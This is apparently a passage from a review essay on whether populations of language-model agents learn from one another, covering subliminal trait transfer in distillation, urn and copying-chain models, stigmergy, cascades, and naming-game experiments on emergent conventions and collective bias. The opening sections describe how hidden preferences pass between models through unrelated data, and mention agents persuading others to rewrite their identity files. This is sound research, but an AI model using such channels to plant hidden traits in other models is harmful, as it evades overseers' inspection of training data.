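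Agents that only exchange messages would not always pass on this much. In the chess experiment, and in another where the student partly learned an arbitrary mathematical function, the student received the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens at each step. When the student in the function experiment received only the words the teacher chose, it learned the format of the answers but could not predict their values. The letter-counting student, however, needed only the teacher's written answers.

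A student model may acquire another model's preference without reading anything that model writes. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own outputs, and a second model's scores for those outputs were enough to pass on that model's hidden preference. The researchers detected no transfer when the scoring model had a different base model or had acquired the same preference from other data.

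It is less clear what a student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student of a teacher that loves owls may have picked up the idea of owls rather than the teacher's liking for them. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of teachers with a favourite colour sometimes moved more toward a related colour than toward the teacher's favourite. A test of only the teacher's trait can therefore miss a real change in the student.

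### A trait that needs a reminder

A change in a model's weights does not always affect its behavior in a new context. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a preference for wolves and trained a student on numbers the teacher generated, with Qwen's standard system prompt in the student's context. The best version of the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The weights were the same in both tests, so the student had stored the preference but expressed it much more often with the familiar prompt. Testing it only without the prompt could have suggested that it had learned almost nothing.

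Nief and colleagues also argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each original table of weights W₀ alone and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

Here α is a scaling factor, B and A are small tables, and the rank r limits how complex the addition can be. The preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both weakened at higher ranks, and neither passed when the researchers trained all the weights. The students in *Beyond Owls* were also trained with LoRA, so their results don't answer this objection. Hu and colleagues partly answered it by training only a model's embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into numbers. This produced the effect even in models that had shown no sign of it with LoRA. Subliminal learning thus seems sensitive to the training method but may not depend on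 LoRA.

### Reading the numbers instead of training on them

Showing the teacher's numbers to a student in its context, without training, would directly compare the two routes. These follow-up studies focus on training, and their closest evidence is indirect. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini examples of the numbers and asked it, over many rounds, to propose the instruction that produced them. It did not name the animal in any of 20 attempts. But this tests whether a model can identify the trait, not whether it adopts it, and GPT-5.4-mini was a different model from the teacher.

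Hu and colleagues' own method falls between reading and training. They kept the weights of the teacher's base model fixed and adjusted a block of numbers, used in place of its system prompt, until the model predicted the data well. They then had the model put this block into words, and 18 of the 20 resulting instructions named the right animal. With these instructions as its system prompt, the model chose the animal 88% of the time, compared with 4% with an empty prompt. The data can therefore affect the model without changing its weights. But the method needed many rounds of adjustment against the data, which a model does not carry out when it reads a peer's message.

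This doesn't rule out messages in context changing an agent's dispositions. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), for example, some agents convinced others to rewrite their identity files, though they used open arguments rather than unrelated data. To test the subliminal case, an experimenter could fill one student's context with the teacher's numbers and another's with numbers the same model generated without the instruction, then ask both for their favourite animal. If only fine-tuned students changed their answers, agents could safely read text that would be risky to train on.

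## How a population can change when no member learns

The behaviour of a population of agents can change as a whole even if no agent retains anything from its input. Researchers often see only the population's output, such as the share of posts on a subject. If that share changes while the agents are reading one another's posts, the change alone doesn't show that they have learned from each other. Several simple models show how such a collective change can occur among agents that would respond to the same input in the same way at the end as at the start.

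### A forum of red and blue posts

Suppose a forum starts with one red post and one blue post, where the colours stand for two opinions or two ways of writing a title. Agents arrive one at a time. Each picks an existing post at random, publishes another of the same colour and forgets everything. This process is Pólya's urn, which mathematicians usually describe as drawing a ball from an urn and returning it with another of the same colour.

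The first agent posts red with probability 1/2. If it does, the second agent finds two red posts and one blue, so it posts red with probability 2/3. If that agent also posts red, the third posts red with probability 3/4. An early lead for blue grows in the same way. By the time the forum has 100 posts, every number of red posts from 1 to 99 is equally likely, so one colour has at least 80% of the posts in 40 of the 99 possible outcomes. If the agents had tossed coins instead of copying, a result that uneven would almost never occur.

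As the forum grows, the share of red posts settles, but copies of the forum that start identically settle at different shares. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the exact distribution of the final share. If the forum starts with one post of each colour, the final share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If it starts with *a* red posts and *b* blue ones, the final share follows a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*).

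The same result explains why early posts matter most. A forum with 70 red posts and 30 blue ones is an urn with a = 70 and b = 30. Its final share of red posts will average 0.70, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 101), or about 0.046. With 7,000 red and 3,000 blue posts, the standard deviation is only 0.0046. The community would change easily at first and later keep to a firm convention, a pattern economists call lock-in. To an observer, it would look as if the members had formed a habit, although the last agent to arrive follows the same rule as the first.

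A researcher cannot tell from the history of one forum that the agents were copying. The sequences red, red, blue (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) and red, blue, red (1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4) both have probability 1/12, because a sequence's probability depends only on the number of posts of each colour, not their order. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) explains that, as a result, given the final share of red, the posts behave like independent draws that each come up red with that fixed probability. A forum that settles at 70% red therefore looks exactly like one whose agents never read anything and each post red 70% of the time. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to compare several forums with the same starting point or change what the agents read.

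Lasting differences between forums also depend on accurate copying. In Bernard Friedman's variant of the urn, each draw also adds some balls of the other colour, and the share of each colour then always approaches one half. This happens even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other. Pemantle remarks that many people find this counterintuitive.

In practice, though, the forum may never reach 50%. Suppose each agent posts the opposite colour one time in a hundred. The expected distance from 50% then shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−0.02), where T is the number of posts. A forum with 70 red posts out of 100 would need about 10¹⁷ posts before its expected red share fell to 60%. If agents posted the opposite colour one time in ten, it would need about 3,200. Two communities can therefore stay different for as long as anyone observes them, even though they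 are mathematically certain to become alike eventually.

### Traces that guide later work

Biologists met a similar problem in social insects, which work as if they were alone even though the colony's activities appear coordinated (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999, *A Brief History of Stigmergy*). In 1959 the French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed an explanation he called stigmergy. Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, explains that work leaves a trace in the environment, which stimulates further work by the same agent or by others.

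Grassé studied how termites rebuild their nests. In *Definitions of stigmergy*, Bonabeau explains that the nest regulates construction more than the workers do. A certain arrangement of material triggers a response from a termite, which changes the arrangement and may trigger another response. No termite needs a plan of the nest or a memory of what it has already built.

Theraulaz and Bonabeau distinguish quantitative from qualitative stigmergy. In the quantitative kind, a stronger trace makes a response more likely, as when ants prefer the path with more scent. Pólya's urn works this way, because each red post raises the chance of another. In the qualitative kind, different traces trigger different actions. One agent might find a failing test in a shared code repository and repair the code, and another might find the repaired code and write the documentation. The project moves forward although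 neither agent remembers the other's work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists shared documents and task queues as further examples in language-model systems.

Traces can also outlast the agents that made them. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes TerraLingua, a simulated society in which language-model agents have limited lifespans and leave artefacts that later agents use. If a technique survives in an artefact after its inventor dies, the society has kept it, even if no living agent could use it without the artefact.

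Dube and colleagues describe a similar process when they compare Moltbook's feed to a distributed external memory. They argue that agents constantly reading and rewriting the feed produce collective evolution, and that this can look like learning at the level of the platform. The comparison is reasonable, but their data do not test it, because they did not trace how later posts reused earlier ones. They also report that the platform truncates agents' tool results to 4,000 characters, so an agent may see only a small part of the feed at a time.

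A feed that shows only recent posts behaves differently from Pólya's urn. Suppose agents see the latest ten posts and each copies one of them. Eventually all ten will have the same colour, and the other colour cannot return. *Pólya Thresholds Graphs* (2026) examines a weaker kind of forgetting, in which the balls added by each draw disappear after a fixed number of steps but the original balls stay. In its simulations, forgetting made little difference when each draw added 0.2 of a ball, but a considerable difference when each draw added ten. How long posts stay visible can therefore affect what a population settles on, even if the agents do not change.

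*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for whether an environment serves as memory. It defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation occurred earlier. In the paper's example, the folded corner of a page shows where a reader stopped. The test compares the environment with an "artifactless copy", which has the same possible observations, actions and rewards but enough added randomness that the former artifacts no longer guarantee anything about the past. If an agent needs more internal capacity to do equally well in the copy, it was using the original environment as memory.

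Their agents were simple reinforcement learners that had to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. An agent with 16 weights per action and the shortest path marked on the ground earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no visible path. Both agents learned, because training changed their weights. The researchers had also drawn the path themselves in this experiment. The result shows that a trace can replace some of an agent's internal capacity, but it doesn't show that a population can do without learning.

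The same comparison would work for a forum. An experimenter could show agents posts of the usual length and variety, chosen without regard to what earlier agents wrote. If the forum's conventions immediately disappeared from new posts, that would show that the conventions had been stored in the record of earlier posts.

### Chains of copies

A population can also change when there is no lasting record. Suppose a message has two versions, A and B. Each agent reads the version that the previous agent wrote, writes its own and keeps nothing. An agent that reads A writes B with probability 0.1, and an agent that reads B writes A with probability 0.3. If p is the probability that the current message is A, the probability for the next one is

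p′ = 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p)

| Probability that the message is A | Chain starts at B | Chain starts at A |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 0 | 1 |
| After one copy | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| After two copies | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| After three copies | 0.588 | 0.804 |
| After many copies | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The probability that a chain holds A approaches 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75, and the distance from that limit is multiplied by 0.6 with each copy. If a thousand such chains all started at B, about 750 would eventually hold A. This happens only because B is harder to copy correctly, but an observer might conclude that the agents had gradually discovered that A was better. Individual messages also keep changing after the total has settled, since 15% of copies still switch versions.

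A researcher could reveal this process by starting some chains at A and others at B. The chains would converge, whereas copies of Pólya's urn settle at different proportions even when they start alike. The researcher could also give fresh agents a single message and measure how often they change A to B and B to A. Those two rates predict how the share of A changes over time. If the population departs from that prediction, something other than copying errors must be at work, possibly agents that keep what they read.

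Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, asked where such a chain ends if each agent draws rational conclusions from what it reads. In their model, a learner hears some sentences, infers which language produced them and then speaks that language to the next learner. Each learner starts with a prior, P(h), which is the probability it gives to each possible language h before hearing anything. After hearing data d, it applies Bayes' rule:

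P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

If each learner then picks a language at random according to these updated probabilities, the chain converges to the prior. As the chain grows, the probability that a new learner speaks a given language approaches the probability that every learner assigned to it before learning, whatever language the first learner spoke.

To see why, suppose the languages in use already follow the prior. The data then occur with their overall probabilities P(d), and the probability that the next learner picks h is

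Σ over d of P(h | d) × P(d) = Σ over d of P(d | h) × P(h) = P(h)

so the distribution stays where it is. Griffiths and Kalish also explain the result informally. The first learner's data enter the chain only once, while the prior influences every step. More data per learner slows the convergence but doesn't change where it ends.

The example with A and B nearly fits this model. Suppose learners give A a prior probability of 0.75, and each message correctly indicates the speaker's version 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, they change A to B about 11% of the time and B to A about 32% of the time, so the long-run probability of A is again 0.75.

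For language-model agents, the prior would correspond to whatever the weights and standing instructions already favour. A population that keeps rewriting its own messages could therefore drift toward the model's existing tendencies, and someone who saw only the drift might think the agents were adopting a shared culture. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) runs such chains to estimate a model's prior, though it cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners.

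The proof requires all learners to share the same prior and the same way of producing messages, and to judge messages by the probabilities with which speakers actually produce them. Each must learn from one predecessor or, in a very large population, from one randomly chosen member. The chain must also be able to move between all the possibilities without getting stuck or repeating a fixed cycle. If agents copied A and B perfectly, for example, every chain would keep its first message forever. Moltbook's agents don't meet the conditions on learners, because they run on different models with different identity files and read posts by many authors.

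The result also depends on how learners choose a version at the end of each step. If they always choose the most probable version instead of picking at random, the reliability of the messages affects where the chain ends. With a prior of 0.75 for A and messages that are right 90% of the time, each learner chooses the version the message indicates. Errors are equally common in both directions, so the probability of A ends at 0.50. If messages are right only 70% of the time, a message for B is too weak to overcome the prior, so every learner chooses A.

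Whether a language model picks at random depends partly on its settings. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) presents a method for testing whether a model's decisions are random or deterministic, which matters when inferring a model's prior from a chain.

The evidence suggests that a weaker version of the result holds outside these exact conditions. Kalish (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, tested the prediction on chains of people, each of whom learned a relation between two quantities from the previous person's answers. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the chains arrived at a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever relation the first person had seen. The same paper cites work that found similar dynamics in learners that were not Bayesian. It also cites a study in which chains produced structured languages when learners had to communicate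 with them, but degenerate ones otherwise. A chain may therefore reach a different result when its messages have to be useful than when they are only copied.

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) models how agents come to agree on a name. The model combines features of the urn and the chain, but its agents keep a record of their exchanges.

### When different agents do the posting

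The average style of posts can change because some agents begin to post more than others. Suppose 60 agents always write in style 0 and 40 always write in style 1. If each agent publishes one post, the average style is 0.40. If the second group then publishes three posts each while the first group still publishes one each, 120 of the 180 posts are in style 1, and the average rises to 0.667 even though no agent has changed its style.

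The population geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates this kind of change from change within individuals. Let z be an agent's style in the first period, Δz the change in its style, and w the number of posts it writes in the second period for each post in the first. If w̄ is the average of w, then

change in average style = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + average of (w × Δz) / w̄

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if agents with a higher z increase their output more. In the example, w̄ = 1.8 and the average of w × z is 1.2, so the covariance is 1.2 − 1.8 × 0.40 = 0.48. Dividing by 1.8 gives 0.267. This is the whole change, because every Δz is zero and so the second term is zero.

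If everyone posted equally often and 27 of the 60 agents in the first group switched to style 1, the average would rise by about the same amount, but the whole change would appear in the second term. A researcher cannot tell these cases apart from the two averages alone, but can calculate both terms by linking each post to its author. Li, Han and colleagues attributed the growing differences between Moltbook's communities to which agents joined and which stayed.

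The equation is an accounting identity, so it doesn't show what caused either term. Peers may have caused the first term, for instance if their upvotes encouraged agents in the second group to post more. A large second term doesn't prove that agents learned, because an agent's posts also change if the feed it reads has changed or its owner has edited its identity file. In this form, the equation covers agents that post more, post less or stop posting. It leaves out newcomers because they have no earlier posts, so a researcher would have to count their contribution separately.

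A population's average can also stay the same while its members learn. If 20 agents switched from style 0 to style 1 and another 20 switched from style 1 to style 0, the average would still be 0.40, although 40 agents had changed.

Copying errors and unequal output can also act together. Griffiths and Kalish discuss an equation from earlier work on language evolution that includes both. Applied to the chain of messages, suppose agents read a random message from a large population, and those that hold B write twice as many messages as those that hold A. The share of A then settles where

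p = (0.9p + 2 × 0.3(1 − p)) / (p + 2(1 − p))

which gives 0.50 instead of 0.75. The agents make exactly the same copying errors as before.

### People who choose in turn

The agents in these examples do little or no reasoning about why others behave as they do. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, in a separate paper, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch used models to show that careful reasoners can also get stuck on a shared choice. Economists call this an information cascade.

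In a simple version, people choose between A and B one after another, each choosing only once. At the start, A and B are equally likely to be the better option. Each person receives a private hint that is right with probability 2/3. They can also see what earlier people chose, but not their hints. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own hint.

The first two people follow their hints, so their choices reveal what the hints were. Suppose both chose A. Each hint doubles the odds in its favour, so the odds are now 4 to 1 for A. If the third person's hint favours B, the odds fall to 2 to 1, which still favours A. The third person therefore chooses A whatever their hint, and the fourth person learns nothing new from that choice. The fourth person and everyone after them are in the same position as the third.

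If the first two people disagree, the odds return to even and the process starts again with the next two. Within a pair, both hints are right with probability 4/9 and both are wrong with probability 1/9, so the group ends up on the better option 80% of the time. After ten people, a cascade has started in about 98% of groups. A majority vote of 101 people's private hints would be right more than 99.9% of the time, so most of the group's information goes unused.

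These people can fairly be said to learn, since they draw a conclusion about the options from what others did. Economists call this observational learning, and De Houwer and colleagues' functional definition might also count it as learning. But the model doesn't require the conclusion to last. Each person acts once, so the group would lock in just the same if everyone lost their memory immediately afterwards. The pattern persists through the list of past choices. The model therefore shows inference without retention, which corresponds to in-context conditioning in a language-model agent. An agent whose software discards its context after every session could play every person in the queue.

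Given this objection, the model shows only that a population can change without its members' reasoning leaving a lasting change in them. Unlike Pólya's urn, it is not an example of a population that changes without any reasoning by its members.

New evidence can affect a cascade much more than an urn. Suppose 1,000 people in a row have chosen A, and someone then publishes a test result in favour of B that is as reliable as one private hint. The odds for A were still only 4 to 1, because the choices after the second added no information. The test reduces the odds to 2 to 1, so the next person will choose B if their hint favours B. In an urn with 1,000 red posts, one extra blue post would hardly matter. The test has this effect on a cascade only if people recognise how little the later choices reveal. Someone who treated all 1,000 choices as independent evidence would ignore the test, and a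 language model might make that mistake.

### Exchanging the agents or the record

These models show that collective change doesn't imply individual learning, but they don't rule out learning by agents in a real population. Those agents could be learning while the population also changes for other reasons. An experimenter could separate the two effects by replacing only the agents or only the record.

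Suppose a forum has settled at 70% red. The fresh agents in the table below have the same models and identity files as the originals but empty memories. The new record contains one red post and one blue post. The last column describes agents that have come to prefer red and no longer depend on the forum.

| Chance that an agent's next post is red (invented example) | Agents copy a random post | Agents keep a preference of their own |
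|---|---|---|
| Original agents, original record | 70% | 70% |
| Original agents, new record | 50% | 70% |
| Fresh agents, original record | 70% | 50% |

If the original agents posted red 60% of the time on the new record, the pattern would seem to come partly from the agents and partly from the record. Keeping the identity files the same prevents a change in membership from affecting the comparison. The measurement should use only the first post added to each copy of the record. Otherwise, the original agents could write their old preference into the new record, where later agents would find it.

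## Experiments with interacting populations of language models

Urns and chains of copies show that a population can change even if none of its members learn, but not whether populations of language models change this way. To find out, researchers let models interact for many rounds. In most of these experiments, the researchers' software records each agent's recent interactions and puts the record in its prompt before every choice. The agents have no files of their own, so their past can affect them only through that text.

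### The naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, used a naming game, in which players earn points by choosing the same name. A group usually had 24 agents, all running on the same model. Each interaction went as follows:

1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each receives a prompt with the rules, a list of ten letters in random order, and a record of its own last five interactions. The record gives both players' letters, the points and the running total.
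3. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The software adds the result to both records and drops any entry more than five interactions old.

The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a group. An agent is rewarded only for agreeing with its current partner.

The researchers ran the game with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three Llama models. Few pairs matched at first, but then one letter became dominant. With three of the models, groups agreed on a letter by round 15. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Rounds are longer in larger groups. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

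An entry stays in an agent's record for only five interactions. The group's convention still lasts as long as the game continues, because each match adds a new copy of it to both agents' records.

### A bias that appears with the third choice

Some letters won much more often than others, though each should have won equally often if all were equally good. The most frequent winners differed between models. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. With an empty record, none of the four models had a statistically significant preference. Llama 3.1, for example, chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials. Yet groups on every model agreed on one letter more often than the other.

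The bias comes from how the models respond to a record. After a match, an agent almost always repeated its letter (99.4% of the time), and after a mismatch it almost always switched (97.3%). These habits were nearly the same for each letter, and they could not produce agreement on their own, because when two mismatched agents both switch, the number of agents playing each letter stays the same. Both the bias and the agreement depend on longer records. The table gives Llama 3.1's chance of choosing the letter its latest partner had played.

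| Agent's last two interactions | Partner last played M | Partner last played Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Match, then mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Mismatch, then match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |

A model that treated the letters alike would have the same figure in both columns. Llama 3.1 favours M in every row, and its chance of choosing M averages 56.3% over these eight histories. Almost four fifths of the excess over 50% comes from agents that have just failed twice. Once M is slightly more common, agents meet it more often in successful interactions, and its lead grows.

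Ashery and colleagues present this as a collective bias that can emerge among agents with no individual bias, which is accurate for agents with an empty record. But a single agent outside any group would show the same leaning if someone gave it two invented mismatches to read. The leaning is already in the fixed weights. Interaction supplies the histories that trigger it, and then amplifies it.

### How many dissenters overturn a convention

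The same researchers tested how easily a group abandons a convention. They filled every agent's record with matches on one letter, rather than waiting for the agents to agree on it, and then introduced agents that always played the other letter.

The share of dissenters needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2, or roughly one agent in 48 and 16 in 24. These two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents had records of only three interactions, played in larger groups and were judged by a different test of whether a convention had been overturned. The stronger letter took more dissenters to overturn than the weaker one. With Llama 3.1, groups that started on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any dissenters. Ashery and colleagues cite experiments with people in which the threshold was about 25%.

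How the researchers started these runs matters more to the question of learning than the thresholds do. They gave the agents records of matches the agents had never played. A few invented lines were enough to make the agents act like members of a long-settled group, much as invented rounds of cooperation restored cooperation in the Trust Game.

### Whether the models recall the game from training

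Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the conventions arise spontaneously. Research on coordination games is probably in the models' training data, so the agents may be reproducing published results. Barrie and Törnberg gave the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what a player should do after a match and how the game would end. Most models recognised the setup as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were less able to predict that the whole group would converge, though many did predict it.

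This shows that the knowledge is available, but a model that recognises a game when asked might not use that knowledge when it plays. The payoffs alone also give a reason to repeat a successful choice, so a model could recommend doing so without having read about such games. Barrie and Törnberg accept that their objection is hard to test, because disguising the letters would not hide the structure of the game, and a completely new game would have to matter to social scientists.

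In response, *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that contamination alone cannot explain the dynamics, citing the collective bias and the tipping points. The argument is weak for convergence, which a model could have encountered in its training data, but fairly strong for the details, because no published study would have taught a model that M should beat Q, or that one dissenter should be enough to tip a population of one model and 16 for another.

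Barrie and Törnberg also claim that the simulation's code discards an agent's other names after a match, which would make later agreement trivial. The published method includes no such rule. Every prompt offers all the letters, and Llama 3.1 abandoned the name M in 1% of cases immediately after matching on it, which the rule would have prevented. Ashery and colleagues also simulated the classical naming game for comparison, and that game does include the rule, so Barrie and Törnberg may be referring to that part of the code.

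Barrie and Törnberg attribute the agents' way of playing to published research in the training data, but Ashery and colleagues attribute it to how models respond to a growing record of play. Neither explanation requires an agent to retain anything from its peers once the record is gone.

### Groups of lookup tables

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, comes close to proving that the agents need not learn. To simulate groups too large to run on real models, the researchers replaced each model with a table. With two words and a record of up to five interactions, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible records. For each record, they measured the probability that the model would choose each word. A simulated agent looks up its current record and draws a word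 with those probabilities.

The entries in such a table never change, so the simulated agents cannot learn anything beyond what is in their last five interactions. Groups of them still behaved much like groups of real models, according to the 2025 preprint by Flint and colleagues, the source of the figures below. This shows that learning is unnecessary for these conventions, but the result does not extend to agents that keep notes or play richer games, where no table could list every possible record.

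The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened the preference agents had with an empty record, and sometimes created one where there had been none. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Single Llama agents leaned toward "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single agents on all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups on QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his".

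Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose with group size, from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100%. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few combinations were exceptions, such as large Llama groups that often failed to settle on either "old" or "young".

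Flint and colleagues explain the effect of size by the shrinking role of luck. If each agent's first choice is a fair coin toss, the share choosing a given word has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points among 24 agents, but only 0.5 points among 10,000. A small group may happen to start with a large majority for the weaker word and settle on it at once. A large group starts almost exactly at its expected shares, and its later course is just as predictable. If xₖ is the share of agents whose record is k, then in a very large group

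rate of change of xₖ = Σ over i and j of xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j) − xₖ

where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with record i has record k after it meets an agent with record j. The sum counts agents that arrive at record k, and the last term counts those that leave it. Full agreement on either word is a resting point of this equation. Often only agreement on the stronger word is stable, meaning that the group returns to it after a small disturbance. When both are stable, the starting point decides, and since every agent starts with an empty record, every large group starts from the same point and ends on the same word.

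The word "misalignment" in the title could mislead. As City St George's explains in *More different when AI agents work together study suggests*, the bias is a mismatch between what agents choose individually and what the group settles on, not a departure from human values.

A larger population can also make agreement harder. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents could coordinate only in groups of up to about 30 for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, according to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still coordinated at 1,000, the largest size tested. Flint and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to what agents see. Each agent in De Marzo and colleagues' design has information about the whole population, whereas agents in the naming game know only their own recent partners.

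*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures how individual agents respond to the balance of opinion in a group. It fits a curve from physics, which in its usual form is

P(agent chooses A) = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm + h)]

Here m runs from −1 (everyone holds B) to 1 (everyone holds A), β is the strength of the majority's influence, and h is the agent's own leaning. With β = 2 and h = 0, a 60% majority for A (m = 0.2) gives each agent a 69% chance of choosing A, so the majority grows. Across three models and groups of 20 to 500 agents, β stayed level or rose slightly as group size increased, while h tended to shrink. Larger groups may therefore be somewhat more likely to get stuck on an opinion that their members do not favour individually. Like the lookup tables, the curve describes a fixed response to the group's present state.

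### Longer records and different networks

In the naming game of Ashery and colleagues, any agent can meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) restricted each of 16 agents to three fixed partners and gave them prompts with a record of 2, 5 or 10 interactions. They tested each record length 18 times on each of eight networks, for 432 runs in all. The agents used Gemini 2.0 Flash and chose among ten letters. In 2,000 prompts without a record, the model chose the letters about equally often.

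Four of the networks were decentralised, with short paths between any two agents. The other four, which the researchers call centralised, had longer paths and often contained tight clusters. A run counted as settled once the number of letters in use stayed close to its final level, even if that level was more than one.

| Network | Interactions in the record | Interactions until settled | Pairs that matched at the end |
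|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

With longer records, decentralised networks settled more slowly and centralised networks settled much faster. But the fast groups had not reached a common convention. Longer records left more letters in use in both kinds of network, and centralised networks kept more letters in use than decentralised ones.

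Mehdizadeh and Hilbert argue that a long record preserves whatever an agent's neighbours have supplied. In a tight cluster, the entries mostly agree, so a long record quickly commits the agent to the local letter. When partners come from different parts of the network, a long record keeps outdated and conflicting entries. Consistent with this explanation, agents that linked separate parts of a network did worse than others in the same network, and the disadvantage was smallest with the shortest record.

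Every condition used the same model and instructions, and only the network and the record varied. The difference in results between records of 2 and 10 interactions therefore came from the text in the prompt. If the agents' behaviour had depended on something they retained outside the prompt, cutting the record to two entries would have mattered less.

In a more direct test, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed 240 records from early in the runs, when there was still relatively little agreement, to two models that had not played, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Claude made the same choice as the original Gemini agent in 95.4% of cases and GPT-4o-mini did in 94.2%, compared with 10% expected by chance. A newcomer that reads an agent's record thus acts almost exactly like that agent. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert intended the test to check that their results were not peculiar to Gemini, so they did not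 report how often Gemini would agree with itself if shown the same record twice. That figure would show whether the roughly 5% of choices that differed reflect anything more than random sampling.

### What a fitted learning equation can show

Researchers also describe agents' choices with equations that economists and psychologists developed for learning in people and animals. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared two of them. In fictitious play, an agent expects partners to keep choosing letters as often as they have so far. If b is the share of recent partners that chose a letter, the letter's value is

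100b − 50(1 − b)

In reinforcement learning, a letter's value is the average payoff the agent has received from playing it, or 0 if it has never played it. Suppose an agent has played P five times, while its partners played P twice and J three times. Fictitious play gives J a value of 40 and P a value of 10, so the agent should switch to J. Reinforcement learning gives P a value of 10 and J a value of 0, so the agent should stay with P.

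Fictitious play predicted the agents' choices better at every record length. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert conclude that the agents adapt to beliefs about their partners more than to their own past rewards. But they calculated b from the same few interactions that the prompt listed, so an agent could fit the equation perfectly without any lasting belief, by counting the letters in its prompt afresh each time.

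This problem applies to learning equations in general. A common one updates the value V of an option after each reward r:

new V = V + α(r − V)

This looks like a stored number that experience gradually changes. But starting from V = 0, the same value equals

αr₁ + α(1 − α)r₂ + α(1 − α)²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the latest reward, r₂ the one before, and so on. With α = 0.5 and rewards of 0, 1 and 1, the latest last, both formulas give 0.75. An agent could keep V in its weights or in a file and update it. It could also keep nothing, read the list of rewards in its prompt and give recent ones more weight. Its choices would be identical, so no amount of behavioural data from such a run could show where the value was stored.

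In *Context-Dependent Parameter Modulation and Phase Transition-like Behavior in Social Learning*, Horibe, Abe and colleagues fitted equations of this kind to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents faced a bandit problem whose payoffs changed during the game. GPT-5.2 soon stopped exploring and tended to conform, so its groups got stuck with one choice, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept exploring. In mixed groups, behaviour changed sharply at a ratio of two GPT agents to three Claude agents.

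Agents with fixed habits can produce a sharp threshold if enough of them are conformists, so the threshold alone would not show that the agents had changed. Horibe and colleagues also refitted the equations for the mixed groups. GPT-5.2's parameters shifted strongly at every ratio, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed near their original values at the threshold. Building these shifts into each agent as fixed parameters made the predictions worse. The researchers suggest that the agents adjust their strategy as they play, in a way that an equation with fixed parameters cannot capture.

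That conclusion concerns the equation as much as the agents, because a parameter that depends on the other group members does not describe a stable trait. A deployed model's weights stay fixed during such a game, so the shifts in the parameter most likely reflect how one unchanged model responds to different histories. A researcher who treated the parameter as a trait might report that GPT-5.2 had learned to conform, when it would stop conforming as soon as the group changed.

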